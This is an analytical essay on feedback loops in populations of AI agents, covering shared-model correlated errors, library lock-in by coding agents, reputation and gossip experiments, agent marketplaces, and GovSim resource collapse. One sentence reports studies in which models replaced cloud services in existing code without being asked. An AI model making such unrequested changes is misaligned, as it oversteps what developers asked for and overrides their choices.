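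When agents that influence each other share a model, a provider that replaces it changes every agent's conformity and bias at once, which can create or remove a second stable state. For example, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents stuck in its less favoured position on the gender pair should leave that position after a switch to Llama 3.1 8B, which has no second stable state on that pair.

A shared model can also make agents err at the same moment. In a large population, independent errors mostly cancel out, so a run of unlikely answers rarely tips it. Errors with a common cause, such as a news report that the model misreads, don't cancel. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 1,000 agents fluctuates about as much as the average of ten independent ones:

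1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

A thousand agents on one model could then cross a tipping threshold that a thousand independent agents would practically never reach.

### How sameness changes the number of stable states

The standard model of conformity and bias shows what happens when agents differ. Suppose all agents have a conformity of β = 2, and only their biases vary:

| Biases | Stable share holding the first opinion |
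|---|---|
| All 0 | 2% or 98% |
| All +0.5 | 99.7% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 50% |

Identical agents have two stable states if their shared bias is weak, but only one, nearly unanimous state if it is strong. With no bias, the two states are at balances of about ±0.96. The boundary is a bias of 0.27, so a shared bias of +0.5 leaves only one state and makes the outcome certain.

In the mixed population, the response curve is the average of the two groups' curves:

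next m = ½·tanh[2(m + 0.5)] + ½·tanh[2(m − 0.5)].

At an even split, the gain is 2(1 − tanh²1) = 0.84, compared with 2 for the unbiased agents. The biased agents are just as conformist, but at that split 88% of each group already hold the opinion they lean towards, so adding a few supporters to either side changes few agents' opinions.

Other stable states could exist even with a gain below 1 at the even split, so we have to check the rest of the curve. The curve stays below the diagonal for every majority in favour of the first opinion, but only slightly. When agents see 80% support for the first opinion, 79.3% choose it. If 95% of the population starts with that opinion, the share takes about 31 updates per agent to fall to 60%, including about 13 to fall from 85% to 75%.

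With slightly weaker biases of ±0.45, the population would have three stable states: an even split and a majority of about 89% for either opinion.

The even split also depends on the two groups being the same size. If 55% of agents have the bias of +0.5 and 45% have the bias of −0.5, about 88% hold the first opinion in the only stable state. Moving five agents in a hundred from one group to the other shifts the outcome from 50% to 88%, a jump like the one in Granovetter's crowds.

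Mixing models is also less effective against a very steep loop. Suppose an operator replaces half the agents in the earlier cheating example with agents on Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's experiments. If the new agents stay honest, the overall cheating rate settles at about 47% instead of 94%, but the remaining agents on the original model would cheat as often as before.

### How alike are today's models?

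Using several models instead of one only helps an operator if the models behave differently. Kim and colleagues tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

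Using models from different companies hardly reduced this overlap. In the 71-model dataset, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on errors about 13 points more often.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option could mislead people too. Either way, adding more models to the vote adds few independent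 answers.

The evidence on open-ended questions is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts, such as a request for a motto. Answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will look similar even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect explains only part of the similarity. It's still unclear whether models are more alike than people, because neither study collected human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues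 also found that different prompting reliably made the answers more diverse, so operators may be able to get some variety without changing models.

### Do models in conversation end up in the same place?

Models might also become more alike as they talk. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or outside information. The agents in each group ran on the same model. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

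The agents kept using new words, but their subject matter changed little. On a measure where 0 means identical content, the last 500 rounds differed from the first ten by only 0.19 on average. Reddit discussions covered a wider range of content than agent conversations on matched topics. Kong and colleagues call this *semantic collapse*, a narrowing of meaning that occurs without retraining the models. "Collapse" may be too strong, since their measure of the range of ideas within a conversation fell by only 0.02 on a normalised scale.

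The narrowing seems to occur even without a shared model or a conversation. Combining models from different families didn't reliably broaden the range of ideas, and a single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in a similar way. Most of these comparisons used only three runs per model and condition, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing models.

Random text inserted every 30 rounds had no lasting effect either. Returning to the same pattern after each disturbance would be consistent with a stable state, but the experiment doesn't show whether other stable states exist. To find out, the researchers could start the same model deep in several very different conversations and see whether each one persists.

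The models also didn't all converge on the same content. For example, DeepSeek-V3's conversations became more collectivist over time, while GPT-4-mini's became more individualist. A classifier could still tell which model had written a text.

### Is there enough diversity to matter?

To build the mixed population in the example, an operator would need models with strong and opposite preferences, which may be hard to find on political topics. De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their nine models leaned in similar directions across the 100 opinion pairs, especially models from the same family. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals. A mix of these models would therefore often lean the same way by different amounts, and the biases would cancel out on only some topics.

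Agent populations can differ more in arbitrary conventions. When Flint and colleagues simulated groups choosing between "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Yet the models had almost identical preferences before they interacted.

Each population in both studies ran on a single model, so mixed groups would be a useful next experiment. For opinions, researchers can already predict the results by averaging the measured response curves in the proportions of the planned mix and counting the crossings. On present evidence, diversity between models probably prevents a second stable state in some cases, but an operator would need to check the particular models and topic before relying on it.

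### How adoption can lock in a tool

Unlike sameness, adoption is a feedback loop. A popular code library attracts users who write guides and extensions for it, which attract still more users. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this kind of loop can lock in one of two competing technologies.

Suppose half of all developers value library A 10 points more than library B, and the other half value B 10 points more. Each existing user adds 0.1 points to a library's value. While the libraries are fewer than 100 users apart, every developer chooses the one they prefer. But if A happens to get more than 100 users ahead, its extra users add more than 10 points, so even developers who prefer B choose A, and A's lead keeps growing. B could have won in the same way if more of its supporters had come early.

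The lock-in happens even though developers have opposite tastes, because the advantage of a larger community keeps growing. If that advantage levelled off at 5 points, nobody would switch and both libraries would survive.

Coding agents could strengthen this loop. Models learn from public code, which contains more examples of popular libraries, and the code they write may add further examples. Agents could also replace the developers' different preferences with one model's. If everyone leaves the choice to the same model and it tends to choose A, A becomes dominant even without a lucky early lead.

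### Do coding agents favour popular libraries?

In tests with isolated tasks, different models show similar coding preferences. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. All eight had the same three favourites: NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. The models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. When asked to start projects that needed high performance, the models chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust, a language designed for such work.

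Agents also have a practical reason to prefer popular tools. According to *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), models write working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche ones. Models' preferences can even override a developer's earlier choice. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models replaced cloud services in existing code without being asked.

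Agents used a wider range of libraries in real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to established projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, compared with the 32 to 39 that each model used in the isolated tasks. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project's list of dependencies. Agents seem mostly to use the libraries a project already has, which preserves old choices but doesn't push every project towards the same library.

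The loop is probably strongest in new projects, since nobody has chosen the libraries yet. The isolated tasks also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models might choose differently in those tasks.

*ADK Arena* (2026) found that five of 51 toolkits for building agents received over 93% of downloads. A self-reinforcing loop could produce this concentration, but the five toolkits could also be better than the rest.

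Nobody seems to have measured the gain of the adoption loop. The models' heavy use of NumPy shows that they favour a library that is already popular, but not whether they would favour a rival as much if it had become popular instead. An experimenter could train small models on code in which two equivalent libraries appear in different proportions, then record which one each model uses. If raising a library's share of the training code from 50% to 60% raised its share of the models' code from 50% to 75%, the gain would be 2.5. In practice the gain would be lower, because people still write some of the code and old code stays online.

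### Fast switching between models

The models themselves show much less sign of lock-in. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites industry figures that put OpenAI's share of business spending on language models at 50% in 2023 and 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's at 12% and 40%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found even faster turnover on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. The leading model usually lost first place within a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had held only 20% of the market four months before the end, and none of them had existed ten months before it.

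Individual firms are more loyal than these figures suggest. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still put more than 90% of their usage on a single model. The market can still shift because spending is growing quickly and firms often add a second provider without dropping the first.

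Private users seem less attached to any one service. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, used an average of 2.8 AI chat services each.

Switching may become harder as firms build more around one provider. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, warns that it can become difficult for technical reasons and because of users' habits. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that large providers can keep customers through bundled products, private data and contractual trust, even when a comparable model is free to download. Taboga also notes that usage of open and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1 appeared, but usage of closed models also kept growing.

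This turnover shows that the adoption loop has so far been too weak to keep a leading model in place while its rivals improve. The loop may still exist. New models arrive every few months, and a much better or cheaper one can win despite the leader's advantage, just as a strong bias can remove a stable state.

Libraries may be more prone to lock-in because existing code depends on them, and changing the model doesn't rewrite that code. The new model may also suggest the same libraries. The eight models that used the same three libraries most often came from six developers, so a firm could switch between several of them and still get code that uses NumPy.

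## Can reputation systems settle into either trust or distrust?

In a standard model of reputation, the same population can settle into either helping or refusing to help. Groups of language-model agents have also done both, but mostly because experimenters switched a reputation system on or off, which doesn't show that the same system can lead to either outcome. Ratings can also reinforce themselves by sending more customers to the sellers that already have the most customers. This usually leaves lasting inequality among sellers, but it makes one seller permanently dominant only if customers favour popular sellers more than in proportion to their popularity.

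### When helping a stranger pays

Biologists call it *indirect reciprocity* when third parties reward an agent for helping others. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and one of the two can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, where b > c. An agent is in good standing if it helped at its last opportunity and in bad standing if it refused. A share x of agents are *discriminators*, which refuse agents they know to be in bad standing and help everyone else. The rest are *defectors*, which never help. A discriminator knows the standing of the agent it meets with probability q.

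Good standing only matters when the next possible helper is a discriminator and knows about it. Helping therefore costs c now and brings in qxb later on average, so it pays if x is above

x* = c/(qb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8, this tipping threshold is about 42% discriminators. If agents tend to copy whoever earns more, a population above the threshold moves towards all discriminators, and one below it moves towards all defectors.

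Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived the threshold for games that may end after any round. If w is the chance of another round, it is

c(2 − w)/(bwq).

This threshold approaches c/(qb) as w approaches 1. At w = 0.9, when agents expect ten rounds, the threshold in the example rises from 42% to 51%. If they expect fewer than about 2.4 rounds, even a population of only discriminators can't keep defectors out. Trust also requires q to exceed c/b, so in the example agents must know each other's standing more than a third of the time.

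### Why trust can wear away

The trusting state is vulnerable to random drift in a way that the distrustful state is not. Once there are no defectors, agents that help everybody earn exactly as much as discriminators, so the mix of the two drifts at random. If the discriminators' share falls below the threshold, a few defectors can take over. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, populations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20, but only 18% of a population of 100.

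Frequent attempts by defectors to invade can protect trust. In a version of the model with a fixed number of rounds, if defectors arrive when discriminators are only slightly too rare to stop them, the defectors spread at first, but at the expense of the unconditional helpers. This leaves discriminators with a larger share than before, and the defectors then die out. If defectors rarely arrive, the discriminators' share can drift much lower before the next invasion.

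Mistakes add a different problem under the rule used so far, known as *image scoring*, because an agent loses its good standing even when it refuses to help a defector. Suppose everyone discriminates and one agent fails to help by accident. This puts it in bad standing, so the next agent that recognises it refuses to help it and falls into bad standing too. With q = 0.8, each refusal leads to 0.8 further refusals on average, so one accident causes about five refusals in total. With q = 1, the chain never ends and repeated accidents eventually put everyone in bad standing, so more information about others can destroy trust under this rule.

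Image scoring also gives agents no reason to discriminate. Helping an agent in bad standing improves the helper's standing just as much as helping one in good standing. If helping anyone benefits the helper, so does helping everyone, and unconditional helpers spread whenever there are agents in bad standing for discriminators to refuse. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reports that errors can produce a stable mix of discriminators and unconditional helpers, but whether this mix resists defectors depends on further assumptions, such as how the number of rounds varies.

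### How the rule for judging others moves the threshold

An alternative rule excuses justified refusals, so an agent in good standing keeps it when it refuses one in bad standing. In a long game, discriminators then always stay in good standing. They pay c unless they recognise a defector, which means in a share 1 − q(1 − x) of their opportunities to help. They earn more than defectors if

x > c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)).

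In the example, this lowers the threshold from 42% to 12.5%. As q approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero, so even a small group of discriminators could move the population out of the distrustful state.

Misjudgements raise the threshold. If observers mistake help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability m, helping improves an agent's chance of good standing by only 1 − 2m. Under image scoring, the threshold becomes c/((1 − 2m)qb). Accidental failures to help don't change the threshold, because they reduce the costs and returns of helping by the same proportion.

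| Rule for judging others | Acts misjudged | Share of discriminators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | none | 42% |
| Image scoring | 10% | 52% |
| Image scoring | 30% | trust can't persist |
| Justified refusals excused | none | 12.5% |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa analysed a much wider range of rules, covering 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting, according to Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review. Only eight, the "leading eight", both led to cooperation and resisted every other strategy. All eight excuse justified refusals. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* adds that a single agent that abandons one of these rules does strictly worse when error rates are small but positive. Rare mistakes therefore make the rules more stable, because they give discriminators someone to refuse. These results confirm that the trusting state can be stable.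 They don't test the formula for the threshold, because they show whether a population that already follows a rule can keep other strategies out, not how many followers it takes to reach that state.

The leading eight also need agents to agree about who is in good standing. If each agent keeps its own list and sometimes misjudges, one agent's justified refusal looks unjustified to another. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how populations can then split into groups that hardly cooperate with each other, which is neither general trust nor general distrust.

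### Distrust that exists only in the records

Nowak and Sigmund also describe a case in which agents follow the same rule in both states and only their scores differ. An agent's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and agents help only those with a score of at least zero. Everyone helps forever if all scores start at zero or above, and nobody ever helps if they all start below zero.

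In between, the outcome depends on how many start below zero. In their simulations, the population still reached full cooperation when up to about 74% did. That figure can't hold for every starting distribution, because scores far below zero take longer to repair. But the case may be relevant to agents that share a base model and all treat a given score alike. Such a population could be stuck in distrust even though no agent had become less willing to help.

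### Have language-model agents reached both outcomes?

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a reputation system called RepuNet on groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents. Each agent wrote opinions of its partners, could gossip about them, and decided whom to stay connected to. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

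| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation matters in these games, and gossip adds little. But the high and low cooperation rates come from different conditions. With the full system on, agents cooperated in all five runs of each game, so there is no sign that distrust could also be stable under the same conditions. A further experiment could start agents with bad opinions of each other and test whether cooperation recovers. It might, since about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive.

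The gossip experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) come closer to showing both outcomes. Agents played a helping game in which no pair met twice, and each recipient posted a public message about how the other agent had treated it. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents care enough about future rewards, general cooperation and general defection are both equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

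Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped. With gossip, average cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The main comparison is therefore again between gossip on and gossip off, but runs with gossip also differed from one another. Qwen3-235B averaged 69% over five runs with a standard error of 24 points, which is about the largest possible for five values between 0% and 100%. Some of its runs must have ended with nearly everyone helping and others with almost nobody helping, although all of them had gossip and the same rules. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggest a similar split.

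I still wouldn't call this bistability. The reported scores run from −4 to 4, so each agent made only four decisions about whether to help, and a group that started badly might have recovered later. Nobody disturbed the groups to see if they returned to their previous state, either.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, used language models only as judges. They asked 21 models to call people good or bad in 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help. The models nearly all agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad, but disagreed about how to treat bad people. The researchers then put the models' rules into a simulated population of 100 simple agents, with help worth five times its cost. When everyone shared the same opinions, the average level of cooperation depended strongly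 on the rule:

| Rule | Treatment of people in bad standing | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Refusing them is good, helping them is bad | 96% |
| Simple standing | Helping and refusing are both good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Helping them is good, refusing is bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Helping and refusing are both bad | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging and supported the most cooperation of all the models. When agents held private opinions instead, it supported the least, with almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but lost much less of it when opinions were private. So a provider that updates the model behind a rating system could change how much users cooperate, even if the users stay the same.

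These are averages for different rules, so they also don't show whether a single rule allows two outcomes. An average of 51% could come from a population where about half of encounters end in help at any given time, or from one that alternates between nearly full cooperation and nearly none, as in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles. The share of time spent at each level of cooperation would distinguish the two.

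Some evidence for a threshold comes from agents that learn by trial and error. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which such learners did not start cooperating by themselves, even with public reputations. They needed either some agents with a fixed strategy or an extra reward. This would be expected if the learners started below the threshold and the fixed agents moved them above it. The evidence does not yet include a test of whether cooperation lasts after those agents are removed.

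In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), learners cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputations and always defected without them. But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation directly to its reward, so a good reputation was valuable even if no other agent acted on it. This can make cooperation worthwhile without any feedback between agents.

### Ratings that attract more ratings

A seller with many ratings gets noticed, sells more and collects still more ratings. This visibility loop doesn't depend on whether sellers are honest, and it can operate between two equally good sellers.

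Suppose each buyer picks one of two sellers with a probability equal to that seller's share of all past ratings, then leaves a rating. Mathematicians call this a *Pólya urn*, after a game in which a player draws a ball from an urn and returns it along with another of the same colour. If both sellers start with one rating, their shares eventually settle, but every final split is equally likely. Half the time, one seller ends up with more than three quarters of all ratings.

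Choosing sellers in proportion to their ratings produces no distinct stable states, although the result looks like lock-in. A seller with 60% of the ratings gets 60% of the next buyers, and the same holds at every other share, so the response curve lies on the diagonal and the gain is 1 everywhere. A deviation therefore neither grows nor shrinks. If someone buys a seller a few hundred ratings, its expected share stays at the new value. The shares settle only because each new rating matters less as the total grows.

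If the probability of choosing a seller is proportional to its number of ratings raised to a power k, the gain at an even split between two sellers equals k. When k is 0.5, a seller with 60% of the ratings attracts only 55% of the next buyers, so the shares slowly even out. When k is 2, the same seller attracts 69%. The response curve is S-shaped, with stable states at 0% and 100% and a tipping threshold at 50%, so one seller eventually gets nearly all the business.

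Even this lock-in can take a long time, because old ratings still count. With k = 2, the total number of ratings has to grow about elevenfold for the leader's share to rise from 60% to 90%.

If sellers differ in quality, the response curve is no longer flat as it is in the proportional case, but this may not matter in practice. Suppose buyers choose in proportion to ratings, except that one seller is 10% more attractive for the same number of ratings. The only stable state is then one in which that seller has all the ratings. But if it starts with 10% of them, the total number of ratings has to grow about six billion times before its share reaches half. If it is twice as attractive, the total has to grow only sixteenfold. A worse seller with an early lead can therefore stay ahead for the whole life of a marketplace, even though its lead is not a stable state.

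### The music-market experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the best-known test of this loop with people, the Music Lab, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Hashemi and colleagues later repeated it with language models. The original experiment had 14,341 participants and 48 songs. Some participants saw no download counts, and their choices measured each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate worlds, each with its own counts.

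Popular songs became more popular in these worlds and unpopular songs less popular, and different songs came first in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment that listed songs in order of downloads. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the most appealing songs rarely did very badly, and the least appealing rarely did very well.

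Eight different results from the same 48 songs don't establish that there are many stable states, because a Pólya urn would also produce different results without having any. A later experiment by Salganik and Watts (2008), *Leading the Herd Astray*, is more informative because it included a disturbance. With 12,207 new participants, they reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best ones regained their popularity over time. Their recovery looks like a slow return to a single state. The other songs may have been returning too, only more slowly, or they may have differed so little in appeal that nothing pulled them back.

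### What agent marketplaces add

Agents that shop for people could weaken the feedback loop, because they can compare hundreds of sellers without relying on popularity, or strengthen it, because they can apply the same preference every time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose from mock product pages and varied the position, price, ratings and reviews of each product. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products. A product's position on the page strongly affected their choices, in ways that differed between models, and better ratings made a product more likely to be chosen.

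In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, agents for customers negotiated with agents for businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If a marketplace contacted its best-rated businesses first, this bias could turn a small lead in ratings into a large lead in sales.

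Neither experiment let a purchase change what later agents saw, so neither measured the gain of the whole loop. An experimenter could measure it by showing shopping agents two otherwise equivalent sellers with different shares of the ratings and recording how often the agents choose each. If they chose a seller with 60% of the ratings well over 60% of the time, that would suggest lock-in.

Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip in a simulated market where sellers could offer high- or low-quality products. Agents generally did better with gossip than without it, but the experiment again only switched gossip on or off. Evidence from live sites is also thin. The moderate correlation between karma and followers on Moltbook is consistent with a visibility loop, but it could also arise because good posts earn agents both karma and followers.

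### Resets, new identities and forgetting

Resetting the scores works only if the scores themselves keep the population in its current state. If all agents help anyone with a score of at least zero, setting every score to zero restores trust immediately. A reset won't help if agents have learned to refuse everyone, or if they keep private notes about who let them down. In a visibility loop, a reset gives every seller a new chance, but with k = 2 the sellers just compete again until one of them wins.

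New identities weaken indirect reciprocity because an agent in bad standing can return under another name. Discriminators in the model above help strangers, so they also help a renamed agent they don't recognise. If a share s of the agents in bad standing change their names before the next meeting, the chance that others recognise an agent in bad standing falls from q to q(1 − s). With the example's numbers, trust can't persist once s exceeds 58%. This could be a serious weakness for AI agents, because an operator may be able to create new accounts at almost no cost.

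A site can respond by making newcomers earn their good standing. Nowak and Sigmund compare the first act of help to an entrance fee. This requirement also burdens honest newcomers, who already struggle to be seen in a visibility loop. Showing some buyers a random seller would help these newcomers. With proportional choice, any amount of random exposure makes an even split the only stable state. When k = 2, the formula for independent agents applies, and more than half of all choices would have to be random to get the same result.

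Forgetting limits the damage from a single mistake. Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review describes a scheme in which each offender carries a label that counts down the remaining rounds of punishment, so an error stops mattering after a fixed time. It also notes that eBay published ratings accumulated over twelve months. But if a record disappears before others can use it, an agent loses less by refusing to help, which raises the threshold for trust.

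In the visibility loop, forgetting changes the speed but not the stable states. Suppose old ratings fade so that the record effectively covers the last 1,000. The seller that is 10% more attractive then goes from 10% of the ratings to half after about 23,000 new ratings across the market, whereas with a permanent record the total number of ratings would have to grow six-billionfold. With k = 2, fading also speeds up lock-in, and the leader goes from 60% to 90% within about 2,400 ratings. But fading also makes the leader easier to displace. A rival with no ratings could reach the 50% threshold with about 700 in a row, while against a permanent record of 100,000 it would need another 100,000.

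## Does exhausting a shared resource prevent recovery?

Exhausting a shared resource doesn't by itself prevent recovery. If agents take less than regrows, the resource refills and the depletion is temporary. Depletion becomes a second stable state only if agents keep taking the same amount while the resource shrinks, if regrowth fails below some minimum, or if scarcity makes agents take more. Groups of language-model agents have emptied many simulated pools, but in most of these simulations the rules kept an empty pool from refilling, so these collapses don't show that the agents' own behaviour would have prevented recovery.

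### Three ways a pool can stay low

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known of these simulations, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and whatever they leave in the lake doubles, up to the limit of 100. Below 5 tons, the fishery closes for good. Leaving that last rule aside, a stock S from which agents take a total of H becomes

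next S = 2(S − H), up to 100.

Suppose the agents take 30 tons every month, whatever the state of the lake. A full lake stays full, because the remaining 70 tons could double to 140. But the response curve also crosses the diagonal at 60, where the agents leave 30 tons, which double back to 60. The gain there is 2, so 60 is a tipping threshold. A stock of 65 grows to 70, 80 and then 100. A stock of 55 shrinks to 50, 40 and then 20, which leaves too few fish for the usual catch in the fourth month.

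The threshold for a fixed catch is always twice that catch. If agents take 10 tons a month, the stock can recover from any level above 20 tons, but if they take 45, it can recover only from levels above 90. Above 50 tons a month, even a full lake runs down, and an empty lake is the only stable state.

If the agents instead take 30% of the stock, they still catch 30 tons from a full lake, but they catch only 16.5 from a stock of 55, which then grows to 77 and then 100. For any fixed share below one half, the lake recovers from every level, so there is no threshold. Above one half, the stock declines from every level, and at exactly one half it stays where it is. One half is also GovSim's sustainable limit for a lake below capacity, so if a lake had fallen to 40 tons, agents that took exactly the sustainable amount would stop the decline but leave the stock at 40 tons.

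The gain is 2(1 − H′), where H′ is the change in the total catch for each extra ton of stock. A partly full lake can be stable only if agents together cut their catch by more than half a ton for each ton the stock falls below that level. If they cut it by more than one and a half tons, they overcorrect, and the stock swings more and more widely around that level.

Proportional harvesting doesn't guarantee recovery if regrowth fails at low levels, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Suppose the fish double if the agents leave at least 15 tons, and half of them die otherwise. If the agents take 30%, the stock recovers only if it starts at about 21.4 tons or more. From 25 tons they leave 17.5, which grow to 35. From 20 tons they leave 14, which shrink to 7. Below 15 tons, the stock shrinks even if the agents stop fishing.

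Scarcity can also change how much agents take. Suppose they take 30% of the fish each month while the lake is at least half full, but 60% when it is below that, perhaps to get some fish before the others do. A stock of 55 then recovers, while a stock of 45 shrinks by a fifth every month. If the agents instead take 60% when the lake is at least half full and 30% when it is below that, a stock of 55 goes to 44, 62, 49, 69 and back to 55. The stock keeps moving above and below the halfway mark but never collapses.

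The remedy depends on which condition applies. If the agents have a fixed catch of 30 tons, a single month without fishing raises the stock from 40 tons to 80, and they can then go back to their old catch. The same closure works if scarcity had made them greedy. If they always take 60% of the stock, it starts falling again the month after the closure.

### When does holding back pay?

The examples so far fix the agents' behaviour in advance. In *games with environmental feedback*, agents switch to whatever pays more, and what pays depends on the state of the resource. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, analyse a large class of these games. Let x be the share of agents that hold back and n the state of the environment, from 0 (poor) to 1 (rich). For a pollutant that decays over time, one version of the model is

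dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(payoff of holding back − payoff of overuse),

dn/dt = k(x − n).

The behaviour with the higher payoff spreads, and the environment moves at speed k towards the state that the current mix of agents can support. For renewable resources, the second equation is slightly different, but the kinds of outcome are the same.

Two incentives matter most. The incentive to "lead a gold rush" is what the first agent gains by overusing a rich resource while all the others hold back. The incentive to "lead an environmental movement" is what the first agent gains by holding back from a poor resource while all the others overuse it. Tilman and colleagues show that the system is bistable if both incentives are negative. No agent then gains by being the first to change, so the resource stays rich or poor, whichever it already is.

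A short-sighted agent in GovSim gains by being the first to overfish a full lake and gains nothing by sparing a few fish that the others will catch, so for such agents a depleted lake is stable and a fully protected one isn't. Protection becomes stable only if the first agent to overfish ends up worse off, for example because that agent cares about future catches or about the kind of reputation that kept agents saving energy in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

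If both incentives are positive, neither extreme is stable. The population may settle into a mix of both behaviours, or it may cycle. Weitz and colleagues (2016) called the cycling case an oscillating tragedy of the commons (*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*). *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) explains that overuse spreads while the environment is rich, which degrades the environment. Agents that hold back then do better and restore it, and overuse spreads again.

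In the model of Tilman and colleagues, the population cycles only if the incentive to follow others is large compared with the incentive to lead, and the environment changes slowly. Suppose the first agent to switch gains 1 and the last gains 3, whichever way they switch. An even mix is then stable if k is above 0.5, and the population cycles if k is below 0.5. The environment causes the cycle by pushing back slowly, as a site did when it gradually promoted minority opinions.

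A cycle can look like a stable state for a long time. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) distinguishes a limit cycle, which repeats the same loop, from a heteroclinic cycle, which runs between extreme states along the edges of the model's state space. As a system approaches a heteroclinic cycle, it stays longer near each extreme on each loop. Someone observing a depleted resource during one of these pauses could conclude that the depletion was permanent, even though restraint would return without outside help.

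### What GovSim found in 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, in the fishery and in two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. The agents chose their harvests privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most models never did.

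Groups running on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku collapsed in the first month of every run, too early to reveal any feedback. Each agent gained 20 units on average, so the five agents together took the entire stock of 100. They never faced a shrinking pool, so the runs don't show how they would have reacted to one.

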